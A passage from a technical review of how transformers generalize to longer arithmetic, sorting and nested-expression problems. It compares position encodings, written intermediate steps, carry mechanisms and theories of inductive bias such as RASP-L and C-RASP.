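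The second layer has seven heads. Two copy the marked digits, five copy the digits of the first factor, and the feed-forward network does the arithmetic in the table. With $d$ numbers in each token's vector, where $d$ is at least 46, the first factor can have up to

$$2^{\lfloor (d-34)/6 \rfloor} - 3$$

digits. For $d = 512$ this is about $6 \times 10^{23}$. Doubling the length takes six more numbers in the vector, compared with two in addition, because the network has to compare more IDs.

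The theorem is about what two layers can represent. Cho and colleagues believe that two is also the minimum, but their evidence is that one-layer networks failed in training, which isn't a proof. They worked out how sharp attention must be for addition, but here they only assume that it is sharp enough.

### When each digit depends on more of the input

If both factors can grow, no fixed number of input digits is enough to compute each digit of the product. When two 15-digit numbers are multiplied, the middle column is the sum of 15 digit products plus the carry from lower columns. Addition has the same problem when the number of operands can grow, because each column of a 30-number sum contains 30 digits. Shared position labels still identify which digits to add together, but the network has to combine more of them than it did in training.

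McLeish and colleagues trained looped networks with abacus embeddings to multiply numbers of up to 15 digits, using eight times as much computation as they had for addition. The networks were nearly perfect within the training range, and they outperformed networks with FIRE on the hardest problems in that range, where both factors were long. They generalized poorly beyond 15 digits.

Finding the right digits may be only part of the difficulty. In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer FIRE network to add as many as ten numbers of up to ten digits each, then recorded its attention on sums of eleven 11-digit numbers. For each answer digit, some heads attended to eleven places, one in each operand, yet accuracy on problems outside the training range was close to zero. Attention returns an average, which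 must be multiplied by the number of operands to give the sum, and the multiplier for eleven operands differs from the one for ten. The network may have attended to roughly the right digits and combined them wrongly, although the attention maps are averages and can hide small errors in alignment.

### Written steps with several levels of position IDs

In the same work, Cho and colleagues avoid the growing number of digits by making the network write intermediate results in a format called a scratchpad. They first tried it on parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The network writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, so 0101 becomes 0110, and the last bit is the answer. Each new bit depends only on the previous result and the next input bit, which can share a position ID with the result. With this format, networks with NoPE or FIRE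 generalized to about 35 bits, and networks with position coupling to 100. Without written steps, NoPE, FIRE and rotary encoding all fell to chance just beyond the training lengths.

For addition, the network writes a running total after each operand. The sum 57 + 48 + 96 = 201 becomes

057+048+096=000→750→501→102

where the reversed totals stand for 0, 57, 105 and 201. Every step is now an addition of two numbers, but the network has to know which two. Each digit therefore gets two position IDs, one for its column and one for the number it belongs to:

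| | 057 | 048 | 096 | 000 | 750 | 501 | 102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column ID | 4 3 2 | 4 3 2 | 4 3 2 | 2 3 4 | 2 3 4 | 2 3 4 | 2 3 4 |
| Number ID | 1 1 1 | 2 2 2 | 3 3 3 | 1 1 1 | 2 2 2 | 3 3 3 | 4 4 4 |

To write the last total, which has number ID 4, the network uses the operand and the running total with number ID 3, which are 096 and 501. Their units digits, marked by column ID 2, are 6 and 5, which add up to 11, so the network writes 1. In the tens column, the digits are 9 and 0. Since 6 + 5 − 1 = 10, there is a carry from the units column, and the network writes 0. In the hundreds column, the digits are 0 and 1. Since 9 + 0 − 0 = 9, there is again a carry, and the network writes 2. With a hundred operands, it would use no more digits per step than with three.

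Each kind of ID has its own learned vectors, and both counts start at random numbers during training. Cho and colleagues prove that one layer with four heads is enough for this procedure, and that the vector size needs to grow only with the logarithms of the number and length of the operands.

Multiplication takes two stages. For 37 × 925, the network first multiplies 37 by each digit of 925, starting with the 5, and then adds the results:

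37×925=581+470+333=58100→52900→52243

The first three results are 185, 74 and 333 in reverse, and the running totals are 185, 925 and 34225. People who do this on paper write each partial product one place further to the left. Here a third level of IDs has the same effect:

| | 37 | 925 | 581 | 470 | 333 | Each running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column in the first stage | 3 2 | 0 0 0 | 2 3 4 | 2 3 4 | 2 3 4 | 0 0 0 0 0 |
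| Digit of 925 | 0 0 | 3 2 1 | 1 1 1 | 2 2 2 | 3 3 3 | 1, 2 or 3 throughout |
| Column in the second stage | 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 2 3 4 | 3 4 5 | 4 5 6 | 2 3 4 5 6 |

In the first stage the carries can be as high as 8, but they can still be worked out from the written digits. The units of 37 × 5 come to 35, so the network writes 5, and 35 − 5 = 30 means a carry of 3. The tens come to 3 × 5 + 3 = 18, so it writes 8. Subtracting the written digit from the product of the tens digit and 5 gives 15 − 8 = 7, which is possible only with a carry of 1, the last digit the network writes for the partial product.

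The networks trained on numbers of up to ten digits and, for addition, on two to ten operands. Exact match covers the written steps as well as the final answer:

| Task and network | Largest problems | Median exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 2 layers and 2 heads | 30 numbers of 30 digits | At least 90.0% |
| Addition, 6 layers and 8 heads | 30 numbers of 30 digits | At least 67.8% |
| Multiplication, 6 layers and 8 heads | 20 digits × 15 digits | At least 78.55% |

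The lower bounds also hold for every smaller combination of sizes. When adding, the networks handled three times as many operands and three times as many digits at once as in training. When multiplying, they handled one factor twice the training length and the other one and a half times the training length.

Exact match is a strict measure here because a sum of thirty 30-digit numbers requires 1,023 correct tokens in a row. If errors are independent, 90% exact match means about one wrong token in 9,700. The smaller network's better score may be partly luck, because Cho and colleagues found no overall trend with the number of layers or heads and suspect random variation in training.

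Both written steps and position coupling were necessary. Without written steps, every encoding had near-zero accuracy at best on addition outside the training range. In multiplication, networks without written steps didn't even learn the training range properly, though position coupling helped somewhat when one factor was short. Networks that used written steps with NoPE or FIRE instead of coupling failed completely at addition by thirteen 13-digit numbers, and in multiplication they reached only about 12 digits by 12. Written steps alone had also failed for Lee and colleagues.

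The network learned only part of the procedure behind these results, the small calculation that repeats. People chose the order of the operations, the intermediate results and the links between them. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only for tasks with a well-defined structure and that designing the steps and IDs still relies heavily on intuition.

### Sorting

Sorting shows what goes wrong with column labels alone. McLeish and colleagues gave networks a list of reversed numbers, each with a letter, and the networks had to write the letters in ascending order. Given a:64957, b:99963, c:10218, d:7141 and e:05781, the answer is d, e, b, a, c. The training lists had up to ten numbers of up to ten digits. Eight-layer networks then had to sort problems that were larger in one or both respects:

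| Test | FIRE | Abacus embeddings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of up to 30 digits | 55.3% | 68.6% | 67.3% |
| Lists of up to 30 numbers | 21.4% | 9.7% | 21.1% |
| Both limits raised to 20 | 14.7% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Both limits raised to 30 | 3.7% | 2.7% | 4.5% |

Abacus embeddings improved accuracy on longer numbers but more than halved it on longer lists, probably because they encode a digit's place within its number but not which number in the list it belongs to. Every units digit in the list has the same ID. FIRE adds information about distance in the text, which may explain why combining the two keeps most of the benefit on longer numbers without the loss on longer lists. The number IDs used in many-operand addition directly encode which number a digit belongs to, but nobody seems to have tried them on this task.

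Looping had mixed effects. When both limits were 30, a looped network found the smallest number in 68.5% of lists, compared with 49.7% for a standard network, but it sorted only 2.6% of lists correctly, compared with 4.5%. McLeish and colleagues take the sorting results as a sign that abacus embeddings could be useful well beyond arithmetic. The evidence supports this for longer numbers, but not for longer lists unless another encoding is added.

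### A blank slot that comes to hold the carry

Written steps keep intermediate results in the text, where the network can read them again. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, studied what happens when a network has to work them out internally. Their networks multiplied two four-digit numbers and wrote the answer directly, with the highest digit first, so the answer so far didn't contain the lower digits from which a carry could be recovered. The only change of format was a space between digits:

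| Format | 653 × 49 = 31997 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Compact | 0653*0049=00031997 | 1% (one run) |
| Spaced | 0 6 5 3 * 0 0 4 9 = 0 0 0 3 1 9 9 7 | 89%, 80% and 78% (three runs) |

The networks had six layers, 4.8 million parameters and rotary encoding. They trained on a million problems, chosen to include many with several carries. In the spaced format, they learned the outer digits of the answer first and last the middle digits, which depend on the most products and the largest carries. In the compact format, they never learned the middle digits.

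In the compact format, the model uses the vector at each answer digit both to represent that digit and to predict the next one. In the spaced format, it predicts each digit from the vector at the preceding space, which has no digit of its own to represent. Satariyan and colleagues think this explains the improvement, but they haven't ruled out other explanations, such as the extra computation that the added tokens allow. Index hints also put a token before every digit, but each hint identifies the digit's column, whereas the spaces are all the same.

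The network's internal vectors at each slot lay roughly on a ring. After the fourth layer, their position around the ring followed the size of the incoming carry, which ranged up to 30. By the last layer, the vectors were grouped by answer digit instead.

To test whether the network used this carry, the researchers looked for pairs of problems with the same sum of products in a column but different incoming carries. Suppose the products in the thousands column add up to 24 in both problems. A carry of 10 in the first problem makes the total 34 and the digit 4, while a carry of 5 in the second makes the total 29 and the digit 9. If the network uses the carry, copying the slot's vector from the second problem into the first should change the digit from 4 to 9. For carries of 10 and 5 in the thousands column, copying the vector after the third layer changed the digit this way in 46% of cases,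 compared with 67% after the fourth layer and 84% after the fifth. Copying vectors at other positions after these layers had almost no effect. In a further test with several other carry differences, averaged over two runs, the thousands digit changed by the predicted amount in 95% to 100% of cases.

The results for higher columns were less clear. In the ten thousands column, copying the slot's own vector had no effect until after the fifth layer, and then worked in only 15% of cases. Copying the vector from the slot of the next higher digit, which comes earlier in the text, worked in 36% to 39% of cases after the third and fourth layers. The network apparently computed that carry in a neighbouring slot and passed it on later.

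This comes close to the intervention test for an algorithm, but Satariyan and colleagues point out that the matched pairs leave an ambiguity. In the example, the copied vector could hold either the carry of 5 or the column total of 29, and the digit would be 9 in both cases. Pairs with different column sums would distinguish the two possibilities. If the second problem had products adding up to 27 and a carry of 5, a vector that held the carry would still produce 9 (24 + 5 = 29), while one that held the total would produce 2 (27 + 5 = 32).

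Nearly all the remaining errors were too high or too low by one. Either a carry that was off by one or a slightly wrong position on the circle the network uses for digits would produce them. The experiment shows that a small network can learn to use something like a carry internally, but it did not test longer numbers, since every problem had the same length.

### Expressions of any depth

In a nested expression, the tokens that matter next depend on the brackets, so fixed column labels are of little use. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) instead label each token by its nesting depth. Most of their proof concerns Boolean expressions, which combine 1 (true) and 0 (false) using ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ~ (not).

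The network counts brackets from left to right, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. It makes a similar count from right to left and uses the larger of the two at each token, so both brackets of a pair get the same depth as their contents:

| Token | ( | ( | 1 | ∨ | 0 | ) | ∧ | ( | ~ | 0 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

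One pass through the network then simplifies the deepest level:

1. It selects all tokens of the greatest depth and splits them into separate runs, here (1 ∨ 0) and (~0).
2. Within each run, attention adds up the vectors of the operator and its operands at the operator's position.
3. A feed-forward network looks up the result, which is 1 in both cases.
4. The result replaces the operator, the other tokens in the run become blank, and everything outside the runs stays as it was.

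The expression is now (1 ∧ 1). The network counts the brackets again and applies the same layer, which leaves 1. Ito and colleagues prove that one pass evaluates every innermost expression correctly and reduces the depth by one, so an expression of depth $d$ takes $d$ passes. Their hand-built network needs only 280 parameters. Like position coupling with written steps, it reduces a large problem to small ones of fixed size. But it computes new labels after every pass, while position coupling gets them all from a program beforehand.

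The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The input must be valid and fully bracketed, so the network needs no precedence rule for ∧ and ∨. The order of the operands can't matter, because the network adds their vectors, which discards the order. This is harmless for ∨, but it would give 3 − 2 and 2 − 3 the same representation. The possible innermost expressions must fit in a finite table, which is true for Boolean values and modular arithmetic but not for whole numbers of unlimited length. The bracket count must be exact, and the network must be able to run as many passes as the expression has levels.

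The network also selects tokens with an all-or-nothing mask instead of ordinary attention weights. The mask removes all stray attention that could cause errors in very long sums, which is a large part of why the result can be exact at any length.

Ito and colleagues also trained networks of this design from random starting values, using only expressions of depth 1 and 2. They report 100% accuracy on deeper Boolean expressions, on modular arithmetic and on ListOps, a benchmark of nested operations on lists of digits. Training on Boolean expressions produced interpretable parameters. If those parameters carry out the same steps as the hand-built ones, the proof also applies to the trained network, so its accuracy at untested depths doesn't have to be inferred from tests.

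## What the schemes show about inductive bias

A proof that some transformer can add numbers of any length doesn't show whether training will find it. Many rules give the right answers on sums of up to 30 digits, and a trained network learns only one of them. Inductive bias is whatever leads training to one solution rather than others that fit the training data equally well. It can come from the network's design, its starting weights, the training method or the positional encoding.

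Discussions of addition often run three claims together:

1. A transformer can represent a rule that adds numbers of any length.
2. Training tends to produce that rule rather than others that fit.
3. The encoding or the data format is what makes training do so.

There is strong evidence that transformers can represent addition of long numbers. Cho and colleagues' construction adds numbers up to a very large length, although it omits the normalization layers that practical networks use.

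The evidence about what training tends to produce is mixed. With position coupling, about half or more of the runs passed 95% on 200-digit sums, so training regularly produces a rule that works in columns not covered during training. It is still unknown whether that rule handles very long carry chains. With index hints and FIRE, ten runs on the same data ranged from near-perfect accuracy to complete failure.

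With the same training lengths, position coupling let transformers add much longer numbers than NoPE or ordinary numbering with a random start did. This comparison shows that the encoding matters, but not why. Ordinary numbering might make the general rule for addition hard to represent, or the network might be able to represent the rule but be unlikely to learn it. Only the second explanation is about inductive bias. Telling them apart requires comparing networks that are known to be able to represent the general rule but still differ in what they learn.

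### More layers, slightly worse results

Deeper networks with position coupling meet that requirement. Cho and colleagues varied the number of layers and trained on sums of up to 30 digits. Networks with one to five layers did about equally well on longer sums, while six-layer networks did slightly worse. A six-layer network can represent whatever a one-layer network can, because its other five layers can leave the vectors unchanged, so the drop must come from training.

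Cho and colleagues hypothesize that deeper networks are biased towards shortcuts, meaning rules that work only at the trained lengths. The attention maps they compare with their construction come from a one-layer network, so the maps don't show what the six-layer networks learned.

A six-layer network might also do worse because it carries out the right rule less precisely or needs different training settings. The reported drop is in the median, and the best six-layer runs were nearly perfect up to 200 digits. If extra capacity encouraged shortcuts, one might expect performance to fall gradually as layers were added, but five of the results were similar and only the six-layer result dipped. Extra layers even helped when the numbers were not padded or reversed, a format that makes the rule harder to compute.

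### Two ways to sort

Sorting provides much clearer evidence that training can produce either of two rules. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks with one attention head per layer and no positional encoding to sort 16 different whole numbers in ascending order. Each number was a single token. The networks saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers analyzed those that learned to sort 16 numbers perfectly.

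The researchers then switched off the second attention layer. Some networks sorted as well as before, and the others got almost every list wrong. The researchers call these single-stage and two-stage solutions:

| | Single-stage | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 16 numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy without the second attention layer | About 100% | About 0% |
| Longer lists | Fails | Almost perfect |
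| Tokens that receive noticeable first-layer attention, 16 numbers | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| The same, at eight times the training length | 8.7 | 3.1 |

The single-stage networks couldn't sort consecutive numbers, such as a shuffled list of 40 to 55, but random lists of 16 numbers almost never revealed this fault. If the numbers come from 1 to 256, neighbours in a sorted list of 16 are about 15 apart on average, compared with about 2 in a list of 128. A single-stage network spreads its attention over several candidates for the next number, and it is less reliable at picking the right one when their values are close together.

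In the two-stage networks, the first layer mostly handles numbers that are close together, and the second handles larger gaps. Gatmiry and colleagues tested this by forcing each layer to attend to a wrong number. Redirecting the second layer made the network write that number nearly every time, whatever the gap. Redirecting the first layer's direct contribution to the output had this effect mainly when the gap was small. The first layer also seems to set an upper limit for the second layer's search, though the evidence for this is less direct.

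The starting weights decided which solution emerged, and the researchers could control the outcome. They trained 100 networks in each condition and changed only the spread of the random starting weights:

| Spread in first layer | Spread in second layer | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26% |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0% |

They suggest that the layer with larger starting weights develops first. If the first layer solves the task by itself, training puts little pressure on the second to change. Which solution the network learned also depended on the task and the size of the network. A larger range of numbers favoured the two-stage solution, and longer token vectors favoured the single-stage one.

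This is direct evidence of inductive bias, because the design, the data and the encoding stayed the same. The solution that used more of the network was better at sorting but worse at finding the smallest number in a list, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule that either simple or complex solutions generalize better. With two heads per layer, even single-stage networks could sort longer lists. Gatmiry and colleagues conclude that the result depends on whether the inputs a solution handles badly become more common as lists get longer.

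Longer random lists expose a faulty sorting rule much more effectively than longer random sums expose a faulty carry rule. As a list gets longer, the gaps between its values shrink throughout, but a column in a random sum is about equally likely to receive a carry from far away whether the sum has 30 digits or 200.

### Short programs

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues measure how simple a rule is for a transformer by program length rather than by number of layers, which is a poor measure. They write the programs in RASP-L, a small programming language based on what transformers do easily. Each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer and can either apply a calculation to every token separately or gather information from earlier tokens, as attention does. Programs have no loops. They can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but they can't do other arithmetic on positions,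 such as halving them.

The researchers conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if it learns its training task almost perfectly and three conditions hold:

- one transformer can perform the task at every length
- a short RASP-L program describes how
- the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fails on longer inputs

They found short programs for counting, sorting, finding the most common symbol and copying strings without repeated symbols. Networks generalized well on all four. They found none for ordinary addition, parity or copying strings with repeated symbols, and networks failed on longer inputs in all three.

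Ordinary addition fails the test because it requires arithmetic on positions. The distance back to the next operand digits changes with the length of the numbers, so a program has to work out that length and then count back. Position coupling removes this step. The following sketch is original, not a published RASP-L program, and it leaves out how the answer ends:

1. Read the latest token's position ID, $m$.
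2. Add the operand digits whose ID is $m-1$.
3. Add the operand digits whose ID is $m$, and subtract the latest answer digit.
4. If the result of step 3 is at least 9, add 1 to the total from step 2.
5. Write the last digit of that total.

The RASP-L program only checks whether IDs are equal or one apart, and it is the same for every length. The arithmetic is unchanged, but the labelling program now does the calculation that RASP-L does not allow, before the network sees the sum. If transformers do favour short RASP-L programs, this explains how the encoding could make them favour the general rule.

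Reversing the answer shortens the program too. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues needed a much longer program to add with index hints when the answer was in ordinary digit order, and networks trained on random sums in that order failed on long carry chains. When the researchers instead picked a carry-chain length first, with every length equally likely, and then a training sum containing such a chain, the networks generalized even on sums with long carry chains.

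Better training data worked here with the same encoding and digit order, though strictly it didn't change the inductive bias. A rule that checks only a few columns for a carry rarely fails on random sums, but it did fail on the new sums during training.

The conjecture has several weaknesses. Failing to find a short program doesn't show that none exists. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues also present the conjecture as a way to predict success, without claiming that the trained network contains the program. Sorting has a one-line RASP-L program, yet the single-stage sorting networks failed on longer lists. The role of varied data is also unclear. Counting networks didn't generalize when all their training sequences had the same length, but the two-stage sorting networks generalized after training only on lists of length 16.

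### Learning the strongest signals first

*Shattered Compositionality* suggests instead that training favours learning the highest digit first. Its networks, which added four numbers below 1,000, did this even in the reversed format, and they learned faster in ordinary order. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had found the opposite with index hints and two operands, so the advantage of reversal may depend on how easily the network can match the digits.

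The proposed explanation is that the network first learns the strongest correlations between input and output. A large hundreds digit in one operand makes a larger total more likely, so it is correlated with the thousands digit of the answer. A single units digit gives no information about the answer's units digit, because the other operands' digits are random. The network has to combine all four units digits before any pattern appears.

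To test this, the researchers replaced the thousands digit of each training answer with a random digit from 0 to 3. The networks failed to learn the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. In another run, the training answers were correct, but errors in the thousands digit didn't count towards the loss. The lower digits were still wrong about 90% of the time, which is the rate for guessing.

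A network may therefore be slow to learn a short general program if the program's parts offer no useful signal on their own. Position coupling might help by making it easy for one attention head to read both operand digits, but these experiments don't test that. They also don't show which rule a network ends up with, since two networks could learn the digits in different orders and still arrive at the same rule.

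### What the formal guarantees assume

In 2025 Huang and colleagues proved part of the RASP-L conjecture using an idealized model called a limit transformer, which can read texts of any length. Its position vectors repeat in a fixed cycle, and distance otherwise affects attention only within a fixed window. The theorem covers tasks that such a model can perform, including those that can be programmed in C-RASP, a related language based on counting. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether brackets balance by counting the opening and closing brackets so far.

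The theorem also assumes an idealized learner that always chooses the least complex transformer that fits every input up to the training length. Once the training length passes some finite threshold, that choice is correct at all lengths. The theorem assumes this preference for simple solutions, so it can't show that ordinary training has it. It also doesn't directly cover position coupling, because each position ID has its own vector and the vectors don't repeat in a cycle.

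The theorem doesn't give the threshold. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, calculated how large it could be. For two one-layer limit transformers that agree to within an error $\varepsilon$ on every text of up to $N$ tokens, they prove that the two nearly agree on all longer texts if $N$ is of the order of the larger of these two quantities:

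$$2^{p/\gamma} \qquad\text{and}\qquad |\Sigma|^6\,\Delta^7\left(\frac{L\,\tau}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits of precision, $\gamma$ the smallest nonzero difference between attention scores, $L$ a measure of the size of the weights, $\Delta$ the length of the position cycle, $|\Sigma|$ the number of different tokens and $\tau$ the width of the window.

The proof replaces a long text with a short one that has almost the same effect. Suppose a head attends equally to 1,000 tokens and 300 of them are 1s. Ten tokens that include three 1s give the same average, so the rest of the network receives the same information. If every long text has a short substitute that works for both networks, two networks that agree on all short texts must also agree on long ones.

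The bound is far too large to explain the addition results. Addition uses about 13 different tokens, and $13^6$ is about 4.8 million. Even if every other quantity in the second expression were 1, the formula would give a training length of millions of tokens, multiplied by an unknown constant. The real requirement may be much smaller, since this is an upper bound. Izzo and colleagues use the formula mainly to show which properties of a task require longer training examples, and report that experiments agree with these trends.

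*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes a more basic limit: for C-RASP in general, no algorithm can compute how long the training examples must be. For a finite-precision version, the known bounds are exponential. The paper obtains a polynomial bound by measuring texts in a compressed form, where a repeated block appears once with a count.

### A few relevant tokens, close together

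Golowich and colleagues explain length generalization by how many earlier tokens matter for each prediction. They prove that an idealized attention model generalizes if, as the text grows, this number (the sparsity) stays fixed and the relevant tokens stay within a fixed distance of one another. Addition with a reversed answer meets the first condition, because each digit depends on only five others, but it fails the second.

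Position coupling solves this problem by giving related tokens the same position ID. In the padded, fully reversed format, the next digit of the first operand is 401 tokens back in a 200-digit sum. With shared IDs, it is one ID away whether the sum has 200 digits or three. Golowich and colleagues prove that, in their model, relabelling the tokens this way removes the condition on distance.

The proof uses a simplified model of position coupling that gives shared IDs only to tokens that matter for the current prediction, whereas the real scheme gives them to the digits in every column. The proof also assumes that training finds the rule with the lowest average error. Because the guarantee covers only average error, the network could still make mistakes on rare inputs such as 9999999 + 1.

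Experiments support the idea that sparsity matters. In one task, networks had to find the marked bits in a text and give their parity. After training on texts of up to 50 tokens with at most eight marked bits, they were still nearly perfect on texts of 500 tokens. They failed when a text had more marked bits than any in training, even if the text was short.

In another experiment, networks calculated parity in written steps, writing the running result after every bit or only after every second, third or fourth bit. Writing fewer results made the output shorter, but each result then depended on more tokens, and the networks generalized less well.

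### How well the theories predict

In 2026, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* compared the predictions of seven theories with experiments on tasks such as parity, bracket matching and binary addition. The researchers trained networks on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They tried 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding, with five runs each.

C-RASP correctly predicted the results for 13 of the 16 tasks in the length-generalization test. The next best theory got 10 right, which is no better than predicting failure every time, because networks failed on 10 of the 16 tasks.

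One of C-RASP's three wrong predictions is particularly relevant to addition. It predicted that networks would fail at the induction-head lookup that index hints rely on, but they succeeded. C-RASP can count tokens but has no general way to look one up by its content. So although C-RASP was the most accurate theory in the comparison, it leaves out an operation close to the one that shared labels make useful.

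C-RASP correctly predicted that the networks would fail on binary addition, but perhaps for the wrong reason. They did better with more training data, and their accuracy varied widely between runs. The researchers take this as a sign that the rule is hard to learn rather than hard to represent, and cite the success of abacus embeddings and position coupling as further support.

They also found that none of the positional encodings worked best on every task, and they write that current theory doesn't explain why. For instance, only NoPE succeeded on brackets of one type nested to unlimited depth, and only in one of five runs with one model size. A task counted as solved if a single run succeeded, so the results show that training can find a solution, but not that it tends to.

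### From small networks to language models

Large language models often appear to do arithmetic with what Nikankin and colleagues call a "bag of heuristics". The success of position coupling suggests two explanations, but neither has enough evidence yet.

The first view is that the heuristics come from tokenization, number format and training data, and that transformers are capable of better. Small transformers learn a far more general rule when each digit is a token and the answer starts with the units digit. Better training data on carries had a similar effect with digits in the ordinary order. But those networks also had index hints or shared position IDs, and they trained almost entirely on arithmetic. This view lacks an experiment that changes only the tokens, format or data in a language model and then shows, by altering the model's internal carry, that an algorithm has replaced the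 heuristics.

The other explanation is that transformers have only a weak bias towards algorithms, since they need an encoding designed for the task. The evidence fits a narrower version better, in which transformers readily learn procedures that find tokens by content or by stepping to a neighbour, but have trouble with procedures that calculate positions. Without shared labels or hints, small networks can learn millions of sums and still fail on slightly longer ones, but networks generalized well on sorting, counting and copying unique symbols without any such labels.

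Even the narrower claim is based on small networks trained on one kind of problem. Models may learn some of what the labels supply from general text, as Cai and colleagues' results with SmolLM-360M suggest. To support the claim for large models, researchers would have to show that the weakness remains after broad training.

Success or failure in small networks doesn't reliably predict how pretrained models will do on the same task. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, small networks learned to find the majority bit in long strings, while five pretrained models answering without written reasoning failed. The pretrained models did better at checking whether a list of connections contained a particular one. With written reasoning, GPT-5, released in August 2025, solved most of the tasks up to the largest size tested, but binary addition was one of the exceptions. Written reasoning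 lets a model spread a calculation over many steps, so success with it is weak evidence about the rule the model applies in a single pass.

Testing the encodings on ordinary text would help. McLeish and colleagues didn't try abacus embeddings on natural language, and Golowich and colleagues describe position coupling as limited to a few synthetic tasks.

Golowich and colleagues tested a different position method on text. The method splits each training text in two and leaves a random gap between the position IDs of the parts, so that the model trains on larger distances. For a model trained on 64 tokens at a time and given 128, the method lowered perplexity, a measure of uncertainty where lower is better, from 17.59 to 14.74. A model trained on 128 tokens reached 14.49. Changing position IDs can therefore help with ordinary text, but this method doesn't label columns, and the experiment didn't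 test arithmetic.

A more direct experiment would train four versions of the same language model on the same general text and an equal number of sums. Two would use ordinary number formatting, and two would use one token per digit, reversed numbers and many long carry chains. One model in each pair would also have abacus embeddings. If format and data are the main problem, the model with the improved format and data but no abacus embeddings should learn a general rule. If the inductive bias is weak, that model should keep failing on longer sums unless it is also given abacus embeddings. Comparing all four on ordinary text would show whether the embeddings make the model worse at it.
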